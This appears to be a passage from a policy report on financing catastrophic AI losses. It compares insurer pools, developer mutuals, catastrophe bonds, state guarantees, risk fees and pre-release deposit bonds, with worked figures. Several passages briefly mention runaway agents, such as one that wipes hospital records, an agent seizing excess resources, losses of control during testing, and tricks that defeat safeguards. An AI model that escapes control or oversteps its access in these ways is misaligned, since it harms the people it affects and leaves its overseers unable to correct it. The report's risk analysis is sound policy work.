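Suppose three insurers quote for the $500 million policy, each basing its price on a different column of the earlier table. The developer will probably buy from the one with the lowest quote, $14 million. Even if the insurers' estimates are right on average, the lowest quote tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

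If the true chance is 5%, the winning insurer has $11 million a year after expenses to cover expected claims of $25 million a year. It may not discover the shortfall for a long time, because there is a 60% chance that it will go ten years without a claim. In that case it will collect about $138 million in premiums and report a loss ratio of zero, while its more cautious competitors earn nothing from the policy. When a $500 million claim arrives, the insurer will have set aside $100 million.

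Large policies are partly protected against this because several insurers normally share a limit of $500 million, so a developer would have to persuade more than one of them that the price was adequate. The danger is greater for specialist policies of $25 million or $50 million, which a single seller can arrange. Reinsurers could refuse to back policies that are priced recklessly low, but they compete for business too. *Some Aspects on Reinsurance Profits and Loadings*, an older actuarial paper, says that in the preceding years reinsurers had often charged less than the expected loss, partly because of "exaggerated competition".

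### Underpricing on purpose

An insurer may also knowingly charge too little. Trout expects competing insurers to do this in a new market to win customers and to collect loss data sooner than their rivals. A company that loses money on its early policies may hope to earn it back once it understands the risk better than anyone else.

Underpricing policies to learn from the claims makes sense for common errors in business software but much less for catastrophes, which produce too few claims. Trout and colleagues also argue that AI loss data goes out of date within months, so even a large collection of claims would give an insurer only a brief advantage. Trout says that insurers facing a new catastrophic risk usually leave the market instead of selling coverage cheaply. Deliberate underpricing is therefore most likely in small, broad policies that include some catastrophic risk without pricing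 it separately.

Cyber insurance shows that competition can hold prices down even when insurers are worried. In Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*, Tim Nunziata of the insurer Nationwide says the fear that one failure will spread to many clients "has been there from the beginning". Yet he also says that cyber rates had fallen for about three years and were only beginning to stabilise.

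Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States, the gap in average loss ratio between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the surge in ransomware. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to some insurers being better at selecting clients and preventing losses. That is plausible, but ranking insurers by results would show a gap even if all were equally careful, because some would be luckier with claims.

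They also argue that soft markets, when insurers compete hard for customers, weaken safety requirements. An insurer that demands better security may lose the client to one that doesn't. In their view, cyber insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in) much earlier if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum standards. That might have reduced both the ransomware losses and the steep price rises that followed. A frontier developer could likewise choose the insurer that asked for the least testing before a release.

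## Choosing who carries the loss: insurers, developers together, investors or the state

Insurance companies could carry a catastrophic loss, but so could developers who insure one another, investors who buy bonds that pay for a disaster, or a government that promises to pay whatever is left. The choice affects safety as well as compensation for victims, because each arrangement gives the developer a different incentive to take care. A captive insurer, which the developer owns, leaves the loss with the developer.

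| Carrier | How much it could pay | How fast | Who watches the developer | What keeps the developer careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers in a pool | About $500 million, or more if the law compels them | Usually after a settlement or judgment | One shared team of underwriters | The deductible, the price and the fear of losing cover |
| A developers' mutual | Several billion dollars | Once the mutual accepts the claim | Rival developers, through the mutual's managers | Its share of the loss and pressure from other members |
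| Investors in catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first | Weeks or years, depending on the trigger | Whoever compiles the safety index | A yearly payment that depends on the index |
| The state | More than the other three together | Quickly only if the law is already in place | A regulator, if the state appoints one | Very little, unless the state charges for risk or leaves some of the loss with the developer |

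### Insurers in a pool

Suppose 20 insurers are each willing to risk $25 million on one developer. None of them would sell a $500 million policy alone, but a pool of all 20 can. Each insurer takes 5% of the premium and pays 5% of every claim, so a $100 million claim costs each of them $5 million. The pool needs only one team to examine the model, so the developer has to show its secrets to fewer people. But the pool only combines money that insurers were already willing to risk, and if they all rely on the same few reinsurers, it may be able to cover less than $500 million.

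Insurers may not volunteer for a pool much larger than this. Trout suggests that the government could then threaten to create a joint underwriting association. Such a pool needs the approval of insurance regulators, who can force insurers to take part when the ordinary market has failed. Forcing insurers to join would increase cover but would not help them understand the risk, and Trout expects the premiums to be substantially higher than a mutual's.

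A pool should watch developers more closely than competing insurers would. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. Competition also discourages spending on prevention. If one insurer pays for research that makes a client safer, a competitor can win that client the next year by offering a lower price. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

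He cautions that under a negligence rule, a pool that insured every developer would have reason to bring the worst of them up to the industry's usual practice but little reason to improve that practice, because safety research that raised the standard could expose all its other clients to lawsuits. Strict liability would remove this problem, since liability would no longer depend on industry practice.

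### Developers insuring one another

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that a British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to new claims over injuries and damage to other people's property, which marine insurers did not want to cover. In 1855 some shipowners formed a mutual. Twelve such mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

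Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and all 12 share the part above that. For 2025–26 they also bought reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion. If a claim exceeded that, the clubs' members would have to contribute more, up to a total of about $9 billion.

Because members share the losses, one careless shipowner costs all the others money. The clubs' boards are made up of shipowners, who hire insurance professionals to run the business. A member must train its crews and meet safety and environmental standards to keep its cover. Otherwise, the club can raise its contribution or refuse to insure it.

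Members of a small mutual have a stronger reason to police one another. Among 100 equal members, a $50 million claim costs each one $500,000. Among five frontier developers, a $1 billion claim would cost each one $200 million, so all of them would want to know what the others were about to release. They would also understand what they learned better than an outside insurer would. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals.

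Sharing also weakens the incentive of the developer that causes the accident, because it pays only $200 million of the $1 billion. The mutual would have to make up for this by charging riskier members more or by refusing to cover a model until its developer made it safer. But if five large developers pledged $2 billion each, the mutual would have $10 billion, 20 times the coverage that Trout thinks insurers might sell.

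That money would be least useful when several developers needed it at once. The clubs cover thousands of ships all over the world, and a single storm rarely sinks many of them. But frontier developers build similar models, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another. If one of the five members had a $5 billion loss, the others would pay $4 billion of it. If all five had $5 billion losses in the same year, they would owe $25 billion in total, and each would get back only the $2 billion it had pledged.

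Five rivals might also find it hard to run a mutual together. A developer would have to reveal details of its unreleased models, and a board of competitors would help decide whether those models were safe enough to insure. The board might hold back a strong competitor, or its members might agree to overlook one another's shortcuts. Independent managers would reduce both dangers. Afroze thinks AI mutuals would need a law to protect them from antitrust claims, since competitors would be agreeing on prices and safety standards.

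A rich, careful developer would have good reason to stay out of a shared scheme. Anthropic, for example, can pay most claims from its own funds, so it would gain little from a weaker rival's promise to help. It would also have to pay for that rival's accidents. Afroze would make membership compulsory for companies above a certain level of AI use.

Her plan also avoids the problem of having only five members. It would create separate mutuals for finance, health care and employment, each including the companies that use AI as well as those that supply it. A mutual would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share losses between $50 million and $500 million with the other mutuals, and buy reinsurance above that. Victims could claim directly from the mutual without proving fault, so they should be paid sooner than in court. This could work well for ordinary errors, but it would offer much less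 protection against a flaw in one model that most members use.

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual owned by frontier developers and cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear operators. It mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the income they lose during shutdowns, so it is a better precedent for policing members than for compensating the public. Trout and colleagues also want experienced insurers and reinsurers to help run an AI mutual, but do not expect them to supply most of the money.

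### Investors and catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers raise the money from investors. A developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to sell bonds. The vehicle would keep the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, much like a premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the vehicle would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bonds ended.

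Investors pay up front, so the money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. But the contract would need to send it directly to victims, or the developer's other creditors might claim it.

Each developer would pay a yearly base rate plus a surcharge based on a new Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would work like a credit rating, with independent assessors scoring each developer's safety practices. Reti and Weil think it could build on the work of organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to accept outside audits and publish measures of their risk.

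#### Three kinds of trigger

A bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. Reti and Weil consider three triggers, which would work very differently in the earlier example of an agent that does $400 million of damage to a hospital group.

| Trigger | When the hospitals' loss would release money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | After a judgment against the developer | Victims and investors may wait for years |
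| A measured event, such as an agent gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Soon after someone confirms the event | The event may be a poor guide to the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Only if the $400 million helps take the total past that level | A careless developer shares the cost of its failures with the others |

A court award is the most accurate trigger, but a lawsuit over an AI catastrophe could easily outlast the bond, so the vehicle would have to keep the investors' money past the maturity date. About 60% of catastrophe bond deals run for three years, according to a Swiss Re executive quoted in Patria.cz's *Z okraje do mainstreamu*.

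Tying payment to a measured event is faster, but the event is hard to define. A trigger that counted every loss of control, like the 80 or more that OpenAI had during testing, would release money when hardly anyone had been harmed. If the trigger also required serious damage, lawyers would again have to argue about what the agent had caused. The evidence would often come from the developer's own logs, so an independent auditor would need access to them.

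An industry-wide total would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure could move the collateral into escrow until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would secure the money early, but the hospitals would still have to wait for it.

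#### How much cover the payments would buy

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year. Investors would also want an extra return of four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and uncertain:

Yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral

They think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. If cover costs 14% of its value each year, that supports about $357 million of cover, and at 10% it supports $500 million. These amounts depend on how they define the multiple. Bond investors usually divide the whole yearly payment by the expected loss. By that definition, a multiple of four to six would mean a cost of 8% to 12%, so the same $50 million would support between $417 million and $625 million.

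The price looks plausible. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reports that Euler ILS Partners, which invests in insurance risks, expects a return of more than 15% from a planned fund for data-centre risks. Investors in AI catastrophe bonds would also earn interest on the collateral, so their total return could be similar. But the price may be a little low, because insurers understand storms and fires much better than runaway agents.

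The cover is very small. The full $500 million would pay for the hospital accident and leave $100 million for the rest of the industry. If each developer issued its own bond instead, its $10 million a year would buy $71 million to $100 million of cover, which is less than the hospitals' $400 million loss.

AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC gains if people take such losses seriously, but even a catastrophe a tenth as large would cost 20 times the roughly $500 million that the bonds could pay. Reti and Weil call that $500 million a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

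The market for AI catastrophe bonds could hardly grow to $100 billion. Investors hold about $66 billion of catastrophe bonds of all kinds, according to newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*, a Greek report. The wider market for investments in insurance risk reached a record $136 billion in 2025, according to Aon figures cited in The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. Most of that money already covers other disasters. Cyber insurance is probably a better guide to what AI bonds could raise, and Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

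At this size, the index would also do little to make a rich developer more careful. If the safest developer paid 10% and the riskiest paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

#### Losses that arrive when AI shares fall

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably push down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own. Trout and colleagues say the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A bond that lost money when those shares fell would add to the investors' losses.

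Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. That would be expensive. Suppose an investor has $100 million in AI bonds and expects a catastrophe to cut AI share prices by 30%. To offset the whole bond loss, the investor would need to bet against $333 million of shares. If the shares rose by 10% in a year without a catastrophe, the bet would lose about $33 million, while the bonds would pay $10 million to $14 million plus interest.

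A smaller hedge would cost less but offer less protection. The investor would also have to choose the right shares, because some technology companies benefit from fear of AI. Worries about AI-enabled hacking have helped raise the share prices of cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike, according to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. A large AI cyberattack could raise those prices further.

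Reti and Weil argue that even bonds nobody wanted to buy would be informative, since the lack of demand would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they disliked the trigger, feared a fall in AI shares or could not tell what they were buying. Trout and colleagues similarly object that developers know much more about their models than outside investors do. Someone would still have to carry out the costly assessment that an insurer would need.

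### The state as insurer of last resort

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program shows how a government can share losses with insurers. American insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). After an attack that the government certifies as terrorism, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the relevant kinds of policy. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

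Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in those premiums and an attack costs it $700 million. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in total. The Treasury pays the remaining $400 million. The sharing begins only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million, and it ends at $100 billion a year.

If total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, according to Carpenter and colleagues. If losses exceed the threshold, taxpayers may bear the cost.

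The federal terrorism risk insurance program has never had to pay a claim, so nobody has seen it work in practice (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). It expires at the end of 2027, but in June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373–15 to extend it to 2034 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The program could help insurers pay for an attack in which terrorists used an AI model, but it probably wouldn't cover harm from a runaway agent, since no terrorist would be involved.

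#### The danger of a free guarantee

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the Treasury's promise. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence that the program has led to moral hazard, and they call it a "straight subsidy". That description fits the largest attacks best, because policyholders repay much of the cost of smaller ones through the surcharge. But the surcharge falls on businesses in general, including those that did the most to protect their buildings, so it gives none of them a reason to take more care.

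If an AI developer had a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, a similar promise to cover everything above $20 billion for free would be worth $800 million a year to whoever would otherwise have paid. The developer would then have no financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion one.

A flat levy on developers would repay the state but still leave the moral hazard. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects funds like this to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, because a careful company pays the same tax as a careless one. He considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

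#### The case for making the promise anyway

The main argument for an explicit guarantee is that governments already give an implicit one. After a large enough disaster, no government could credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue an important industry. Developers can count on some of that help without paying for it. If the government promises the money in advance, it can demand fees, security measures and information in return.

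A guarantee can also keep private insurers in the market. Trout and colleagues report that after insurers excluded terrorism from their policies in 2001, borrowers could not meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, which grounded commercial aircraft and stopped major construction projects. If insurers stopped covering AI after a catastrophe, companies with no connection to the catastrophe might have to stop using AI.

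A government also has information that private insurers can't get. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal guarantee for AI losses in stages, modelled on the American nuclear liability law. Some industry officials also want a guarantee, according to Hindustan Times, although developers and insurers would both benefit if taxpayers covered the largest losses.

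#### Charging developers for the risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state charge developers directly for the risk they create. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the chance of various disasters and the harm they would do. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million if the chance were 1 in 10,000 and $1 billion if it were 1 in 1,000.

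A government agency would estimate the harm, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely it is. The experts would include developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. Trout therefore proposes ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and making sure that most of the experts are independent.

He would also reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say a disaster is likelier than 1 in 1,000, but the group's average prediction was that only 15% would. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so those experts get ln(30 ÷ 15), or about 0.69. The other 70%, whose predicted share was 85%, get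 about −0.19.

People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, and the method relies on this. Someone with an unusual view therefore expects it to be more common than other people do, and has the best chance of a bonus by stating it honestly. The method works only if most of the others are honest too. It also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who share a mistake can all score well. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

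He recommends spending some of the fees on safety research, with larger grants for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he has in mind, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $25 million, $20 million of it public money, whereas a project with $5 million from a single developer would get no public money. Developers could exploit this by agreeing to fund one another's projects, so the state would have to watch for collusion.

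The fee would work even for disasters that no government could pay for, such as human extinction, because the developer would pay it beforehand. But it might not affect how long a developer tests a model before release. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, which is the same whether the developer tests for a day or six months. He criticises earlier nuclear fees for a similar weakness. They depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. To reward testing, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards and release plans as well as the size of its model.

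### Dividing a $20 billion loss

Trout and colleagues sketch a combination of these carriers in which each pays for one layer of a catastrophic loss. They give no amounts, so the figures in this example are invented. A developer's model causes $20 billion of damage, and the developer is liable for all of it. The developer belongs to a mutual with four other developers of equal size.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
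|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | The developer, as its deductible | $2 billion |
| Next $6 billion | The mutual's five members, at $1.2 billion each | $6 billion |
| Next $500 million | Investors in catastrophe bonds | $500 million |
| Last $11.5 billion | The state | $11.5 billion |

The developer pays $3.2 billion in total, or 16% of the loss, including its share of the mutual's payment. The state pays more than half. If the same flaw caused another $20 billion loss at a second member, each of the five members would owe the mutual $2.4 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The first loss would already have used up the investors' money, and the state's bill would rise to $23.5 billion.

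The layers also affect whether the developer tests its model properly. Suppose the $20 billion accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and another round of tests, costing $100 million, would reduce that chance to 1%. The tests would reduce expected harm by $200 million a year. The developer's savings would depend on whether the other carriers lower their charges when the risk falls.

| Charges and sharing | What the developer saves in a year | Does it run the tests? |
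|---|---|---|
| No carrier lowers its charges | $32 million | No |
| The mutual and the investors lower theirs, and the state's guarantee is free | $85 million | No |
| The state also charges a fee based on risk | $200 million | Yes |
| The state's guarantee is free, but the developer pays 20% of the state's layer | $108 million | Yes |

In this example, a free guarantee is enough to make the developer skip the tests, even though the mutual and the investors price the risk perfectly. The state can correct this by charging a fee or by making the developer pay part of the last layer, as insurers do under the terrorism program. The second method doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk, but the developer must be able to pay $5.5 billion after an accident. A small developer would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the state would have to charge it a fee in advance.

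## Bonds a developer posts before release

A developer forfeits a bond only if it causes a defined harm or breaks a promise. Trout (2024) would charge a fee for each training run, which the developer would not get back even if the model never harmed anyone.

### Where the money goes

The beneficiary of a surety bond, such as a state agency, sets the duty and the amount. The surety charges the developer a nonrefundable fee, which *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) puts at 1% to 5% of the bond. If the agency makes a claim, the surety checks it before paying, then bills the developer.

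The surety loses money only if the developer fails in its duty and can't repay the surety for the claim. Suppose a $1 billion bond has a 2% chance a year of a full claim. An insurer covering that risk would expect to pay $20 million a year. If the developer could repay the surety in 19 cases out of 20, the surety would expect to lose only $1 million a year. A surety for a rich developer therefore has much more reason to study the developer's accounts than its model.

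The deposit for an assurance bond earns interest. After an agreed period, the developer asks for a refund and presents evidence that the harm did not occur. If the harm did occur, the agency uses some or all of the deposit to repair the damage or compensate victims. Trout notes that moral hazard tends to grow with an insurance policy's limit. A larger deposit doesn't have this effect, because it puts more of the developer's own money at risk.

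A bond may give a developer no stronger incentive than liability would. A solvent company that would have paid its victims $400 million anyway loses no more if the money comes from its deposit. The bond matters more for a developer that might have spent the money or gone bankrupt before a court ruled. But if that developer borrowed the deposit from lenders who could not pursue its other assets, the lenders would bear the loss, much like investors in a catastrophe bond.

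### From bottle deposits to unknown hazards

The economists Robert Solow and Edwin Mills proposed an early version of such a bond in 1971 and 1972. A company would pay a charge equal to the harm its materials would do if it disposed of them in the worst possible way. It would get the money back if it disposed of them safely, as with a deposit on a glass bottle.

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, extended the idea to activities with no precedent. He worried about surprises like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. His bond has two parts:

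Bond = expected cost of the familiar parts of the activity + conjectured cost of the new parts

The conjectured cost is the worst loss that would not greatly surprise the authority. Perrings counts it in full instead of multiplying it by a probability, because there are no data to calculate one from. For an AI release, the familiar risk might be wrong answers to customers' questions, with an expected cost of $50 million. If the worst believable accident with a new kind of agent would cost $950 million, the bond would be the sum of the two, $1 billion.

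The authority would revise the bond as it learned more, which gives the developer a reason to pay for research. If each dollar on deposit costs the developer eight cents a year, research that led the authority to cut the bond from $1 billion to $600 million would save $32 million a year. Perrings adds that a large enough bond can delay a launch. He also warns that company-funded research will tend to understate the harm, so the authority would need evidence of its own.

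Costanza and Perrings brought the idea to a wider audience in 1990 with *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. They argue that existing regulation leads to legal confrontation and government intrusion into companies, and suppresses innovation. Under their bond, a company that wants to act has to show that it has done no harm.

This would make a large difference in the hospital example if nobody could establish whether the developer's agent had wiped the records. In an ordinary lawsuit, the hospitals would lose because they have to prove their case. Under an assurance bond, the developer would not get its $400 million back until it had shown that its agent was not responsible. Withholding the money would not by itself compensate the hospitals, so the law would also have to specify how much evidence they needed to be paid.

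#### A test with a computer game

Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the idea on 36 people, including students, scientists and staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years, deciding how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first the company paid for damage after it occurred. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to an assurance bond.

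Over 101 games, players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit under the first system as under the bond, even after adjusting for the advantage the game gave the bond. This large effect is hard to interpret because the bond always came second and players improved with practice. A pause and a message at the switch also gave them a chance to rethink their strategy. Cornwell and Costanza expected the bond to help most when penalties were hardest to predict, but found no significant evidence of this. They call their results preliminary.

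The computer also measured each company's waste exactly and calculated the refund from it. An agency would find it much harder to decide whether an AI model had contributed to a cyberattack.

#### The critics' objections

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies three problems with bonds: moral hazard, companies' limited access to cash, and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect the agency as well as the company, because an agency that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find fault. A safe company may be unable to raise the deposit. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the likely harm, so a large forfeiture would probably need to be authorized by statute.

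Their main example is pollution that runs off farmland. Many farms can pollute one river, and it is hard to tell how much of the pollution came from each. An investigator would face a similar problem if a criminal had used several companies' models to plan an attack.

### What happened at mines and wells

American law has required coal companies to post bonds before they start digging since 1977. Each bond must cover what the government would spend to restore the land if the company doesn't. Oil and gas companies that drill on federal land must also post bonds, to make sure they plug their wells and clean up the sites.

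The oil and gas bonds were far too small to cover cleanup. The minimum bond for a single lease was $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost about $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. If nobody could collect the rest from the company, it could save almost $18,000 by giving up the average bond instead of cleaning up a low-cost well. Costanza and Cornwell describe the same problem at some mines, where giving up the bond cost the company less than restoring the land.

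Coal regulators also let some companies guarantee themselves, an arrangement called self-bonding. A company could qualify with a good credit rating or by passing tests of its net worth and debts, and it deposited nothing. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees in total. Alpha had guaranteed $411 million of work in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million during the bankruptcy. For months, the states might have needed the guarantees while they were worth the least, but the companies or their successors later replaced them with other bonds.

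Other bonds expire too early. Land developers who destroy a wetland under a federal permit may have to create another and provide financial security for it. UC Davis School of Law (2023) reports that the security generally lasts five to ten years, which is too short to tell whether the new wetland will function as intended.

Bonds can still be useful despite these failures. Boyd, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed American assurance rules and concluded that they had significantly improved deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of costs, though they could be better. Even a bond that provides only $2,122 towards a well leaves the government with less to pay.

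A frontier developer would probably ask to guarantee its own bond, and Anthropic has enough cash to pass almost any test of net worth. Coal companies also looked financially strong until coal prices fell and weakened all of them at once. A serious AI accident could similarly reduce the value of the company that had to pay for it and of other AI companies that might have lent it money.

### Designing a bond for a model release

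No government or major policy organisation appears to have proposed that AI developers post a returnable bond before release. The nearest proposals would instead pass losses to investors. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes that investors take on liabilities from present-day AI systems, with higher yields for riskier systems. A proposal in AI Frontiers would use catastrophe bonds.

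As an example with invented amounts, a developer might have to deposit a returnable bond of $1 billion for a hosted frontier model. The agency could reserve $750 million for harm and $250 million for broken promises, such as skipping a test the developer had said it would run. The two parts need separate rules.

| | Forfeiture for harm | Forfeiture for a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to establish | The model contributed to the harm, and what the harm cost | The developer did not do what it had declared |
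| When the decision can come | Possibly years after release | Before release or soon after it |
| Who should receive the money | The victims | A public fund that the deciding body does not control |
| Main weakness | A careless developer usually gets its money back | A developer can keep every promise and still cause a disaster |

Suppose a $100 million round of tests would reduce the yearly chance of a very large accident from 2% to 1%. Over three years, the developer's chance of losing its $750 million deposit would fall from about 5.9% to 3.0%. This would reduce its expected loss from the deposit by about $22 million, far less than the tests cost. The developer might still run them because it could owe more than the deposit, but about 94% of developers that skipped them would get all their money back.

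The rule for broken promises can be much more effective. If inspectors would discover a skipped test half the time, skipping it would save the developer $100 million but lose it $125 million on average, so the developer would run the test. To work, the forfeiture must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught, which is $200 million here. It would have to be larger if skipping the test also let the developer start selling the model earlier.

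A developer could respond by promising only easy tests, so the agency would have to approve the list of tests before accepting the deposit. A bad result on an honest test should not cost the developer money. The developer should lose money for hiding a near miss but not for reporting one, for the same reason that an insurer shouldn't charge by the number of reports.

The harm part of the bond is still worth having, because victims such as the hospitals could collect from it without waiting for the developer to sell assets. The developer would then have to restore the full deposit or withdraw the model.

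#### Who decides

Costanza and Cornwell propose a quasi-judicial body that would use independent scientific advice to settle disputes over refunds. They also see a case for a new agency to administer the bonds. For AI, an outside auditor could establish the facts from the developer's logs and test records, and a panel of lawyers and technical experts could decide whether the developer had broken its promise or caused harm. The developer could appeal to a court, but the money would stay in the account until the court ruled.

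Before a refund, the panel could ask the developer to account for every serious incident, give auditors access to its records and show that no plausible claim remained open. It could not sensibly ask for proof that the model would never do harm. If these records were missing, the developer should have to wait for its refund, because otherwise it could benefit from not keeping them.

Interest on the deposit could pay for independent tests. At 4%, a $1 billion deposit would produce $40 million a year. But the developer would then earn nothing on its deposit, which would make the bond considerably more expensive.

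#### How long to keep the deposit

For a hosted model, the agency could keep the deposit until the developer withdrew the model, and for perhaps two years afterwards to allow for late claims. It could return part of the money earlier if the model had a good record in wide use. An automatic refund on a fixed date would be simpler, but the agency would have to prove its case before that date, which would move the burden of proof back to the public.

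A developer that released four models a year and posted a separate $1 billion bond for each, held for three years, would eventually have $12 billion tied up. A single bond covering all of its models would be cheaper, but the agency would need to be able to increase it when the developer released a more dangerous model.

Bonds are hardest to design for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded and so can never show that the danger has ended. The agency could keep the deposit for ten years, or until other models were so much more capable that the old one added little risk. Either rule could return the money too soon, as with the wetlands. The developer's promises about what it will do after release also offer less protection, because it no longer controls the model. So the bond would have to depend mainly on what the developer did before release,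 including whether it tested the model with the safeguards removed.

### What a $1 billion deposit costs

Suppose the developer's investors expect a return of 12% a year and the deposit earns 4%. The developer gives up the difference:

$1 billion × (12% − 4%) × 3 years = $240 million

If the developer bears this cost at the end of each year, its present value on the day of release is about $192 million at a 12% discount rate. Returning a third of the deposit each year would reduce the undiscounted cost from $240 million to $160 million. If the agency kept the interest to fund independent tests, a deposit held in full for three years would cost $360 million.

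For open weights, the undiscounted cost would keep growing by $80 million a year. In present value, a ten-year deposit would cost about $452 million and a permanent one about $667 million, or two-thirds as much as a $1 billion tax.

Costanza and Cornwell expected the difference between the two returns to be minimal on average. That expectation is clearly wrong for a company that has to raise the deposit from investors who want 12%. It may be nearly right for Anthropic, which already holds more than a hundred times the deposit in cash and short-term investments. If the $1 billion would have stayed in similar investments anyway, moving it into the account costs Anthropic very little. Even the full $80 million a year is less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

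A surety bond could be cheaper than a deposit. At a fee of 1% to 5% a year, a $1 billion bond would cost $30 million to $150 million over three years. But if the surety demanded $1 billion of cash as collateral, the developer would pay the fee and still bear most of the cost of a deposit.

Neither kind of bond could realistically cover the worst accidents. Costanza and Cornwell want the bond to equal the best current estimate of the largest possible damage. If that estimate were $100 billion, AIUC's figure for a catastrophe, the bond would tie up about three-quarters of Anthropic's cash and cost $8 billion a year at the same 8% difference. The deposit would have to be much smaller than the worst-case damage, so the developer would still be judgment-proof for any damage above the deposit that it couldn't pay.

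### Developers that cannot raise the deposit

A company with $50 million in revenue could not post a $1 billion bond, and would find even $100 million difficult. If its investors wanted a 25% annual return and the deposit earned 4%, the $100 million bond would cost $21 million a year, or 42% of revenue. A surety might charge $5 million, but it would probably want collateral from a company this small.

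Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large companies, but argue that a company that can't bear the financial responsibility for a dangerous activity should not pass the cost on to the public. It can join with others to provide the money, or switch to something safer that needs a smaller bond. This argument is strong when a small developer wants to publish the weights of a model that could do $400 million of damage, because without a bond the victims would collect almost nothing.

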